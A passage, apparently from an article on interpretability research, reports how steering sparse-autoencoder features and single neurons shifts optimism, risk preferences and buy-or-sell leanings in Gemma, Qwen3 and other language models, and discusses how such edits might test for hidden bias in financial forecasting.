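Chen, Didisheim and colleagues examined Gemma with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one concept. They could then strengthen or weaken a feature while Gemma answered. In one experiment, Gemma classified more than two million short news alerts about companies as good or bad for the share price, and labeled 67.6 percent of them good. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment lowered that figure to as little as 58.4 percent, and strengthening it raised the figure to as much as 77.4 percent.

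The paper describes Gemma's initial optimism as a bias, but some of it was probably justified, because the shares rose by an average of about 0.3 percent on the day of an alert. The more useful result is that the change was gradual, whereas prompting Gemma to be less optimistic made it call almost every alert bad.

Instructions in the prompt also had side effects. Telling Gemma to be more risk-averse changed its activity on unrelated topics, and strong enough instructions made it prefer a project worth $7 million to an equally risky one worth $12 million. Directly strengthening a risk-aversion feature did not cause this mistake.

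Even a single neuron can shift a model's leanings. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, gave five models equal amounts of good and bad evidence about 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell. They scored the answers as

score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Gao and colleagues tuned, scored +0.575, which means it chose to buy about 79 percent of the time. Subtracting 11.44 from the activity of one neuron brought the score to −0.010. Across all five models, no score on seven standard benchmarks of general ability changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

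The same neuron also affected how Qwen3-8B did research. When the model had to search earnings calls before deciding, turning the neuron down increased the share of its searches that looked for bad news by 88 percent. But Park and colleagues had to subtract 34.42 to make the model neutral in this task, three times as much as before. A correction that is the right size for one format may therefore be far too small for another, and tests of a debiased forecaster would need to check for this.

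Neither of these studies measured extrapolation, and a neutral score does not rule it out. A model that always bought after a rise and sold after a fall could score zero if rises and falls were equally common. Correcting extrapolation requires changing how strongly the model's answer responds to past returns. Park and colleagues instead shifted the answer towards buying or selling overall.

Their method could still help test for hidden bias. Researchers could look for a neuron in the tuned Qwen3-32B that, when changed, brings back the old loading on the latest return. They would need to run the same test on a model that had never extrapolated, because changing a neuron can also create a new leaning. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B initially had almost no preference for buying or selling, yet changing one neuron could make either model buy, or sell, nearly every time.
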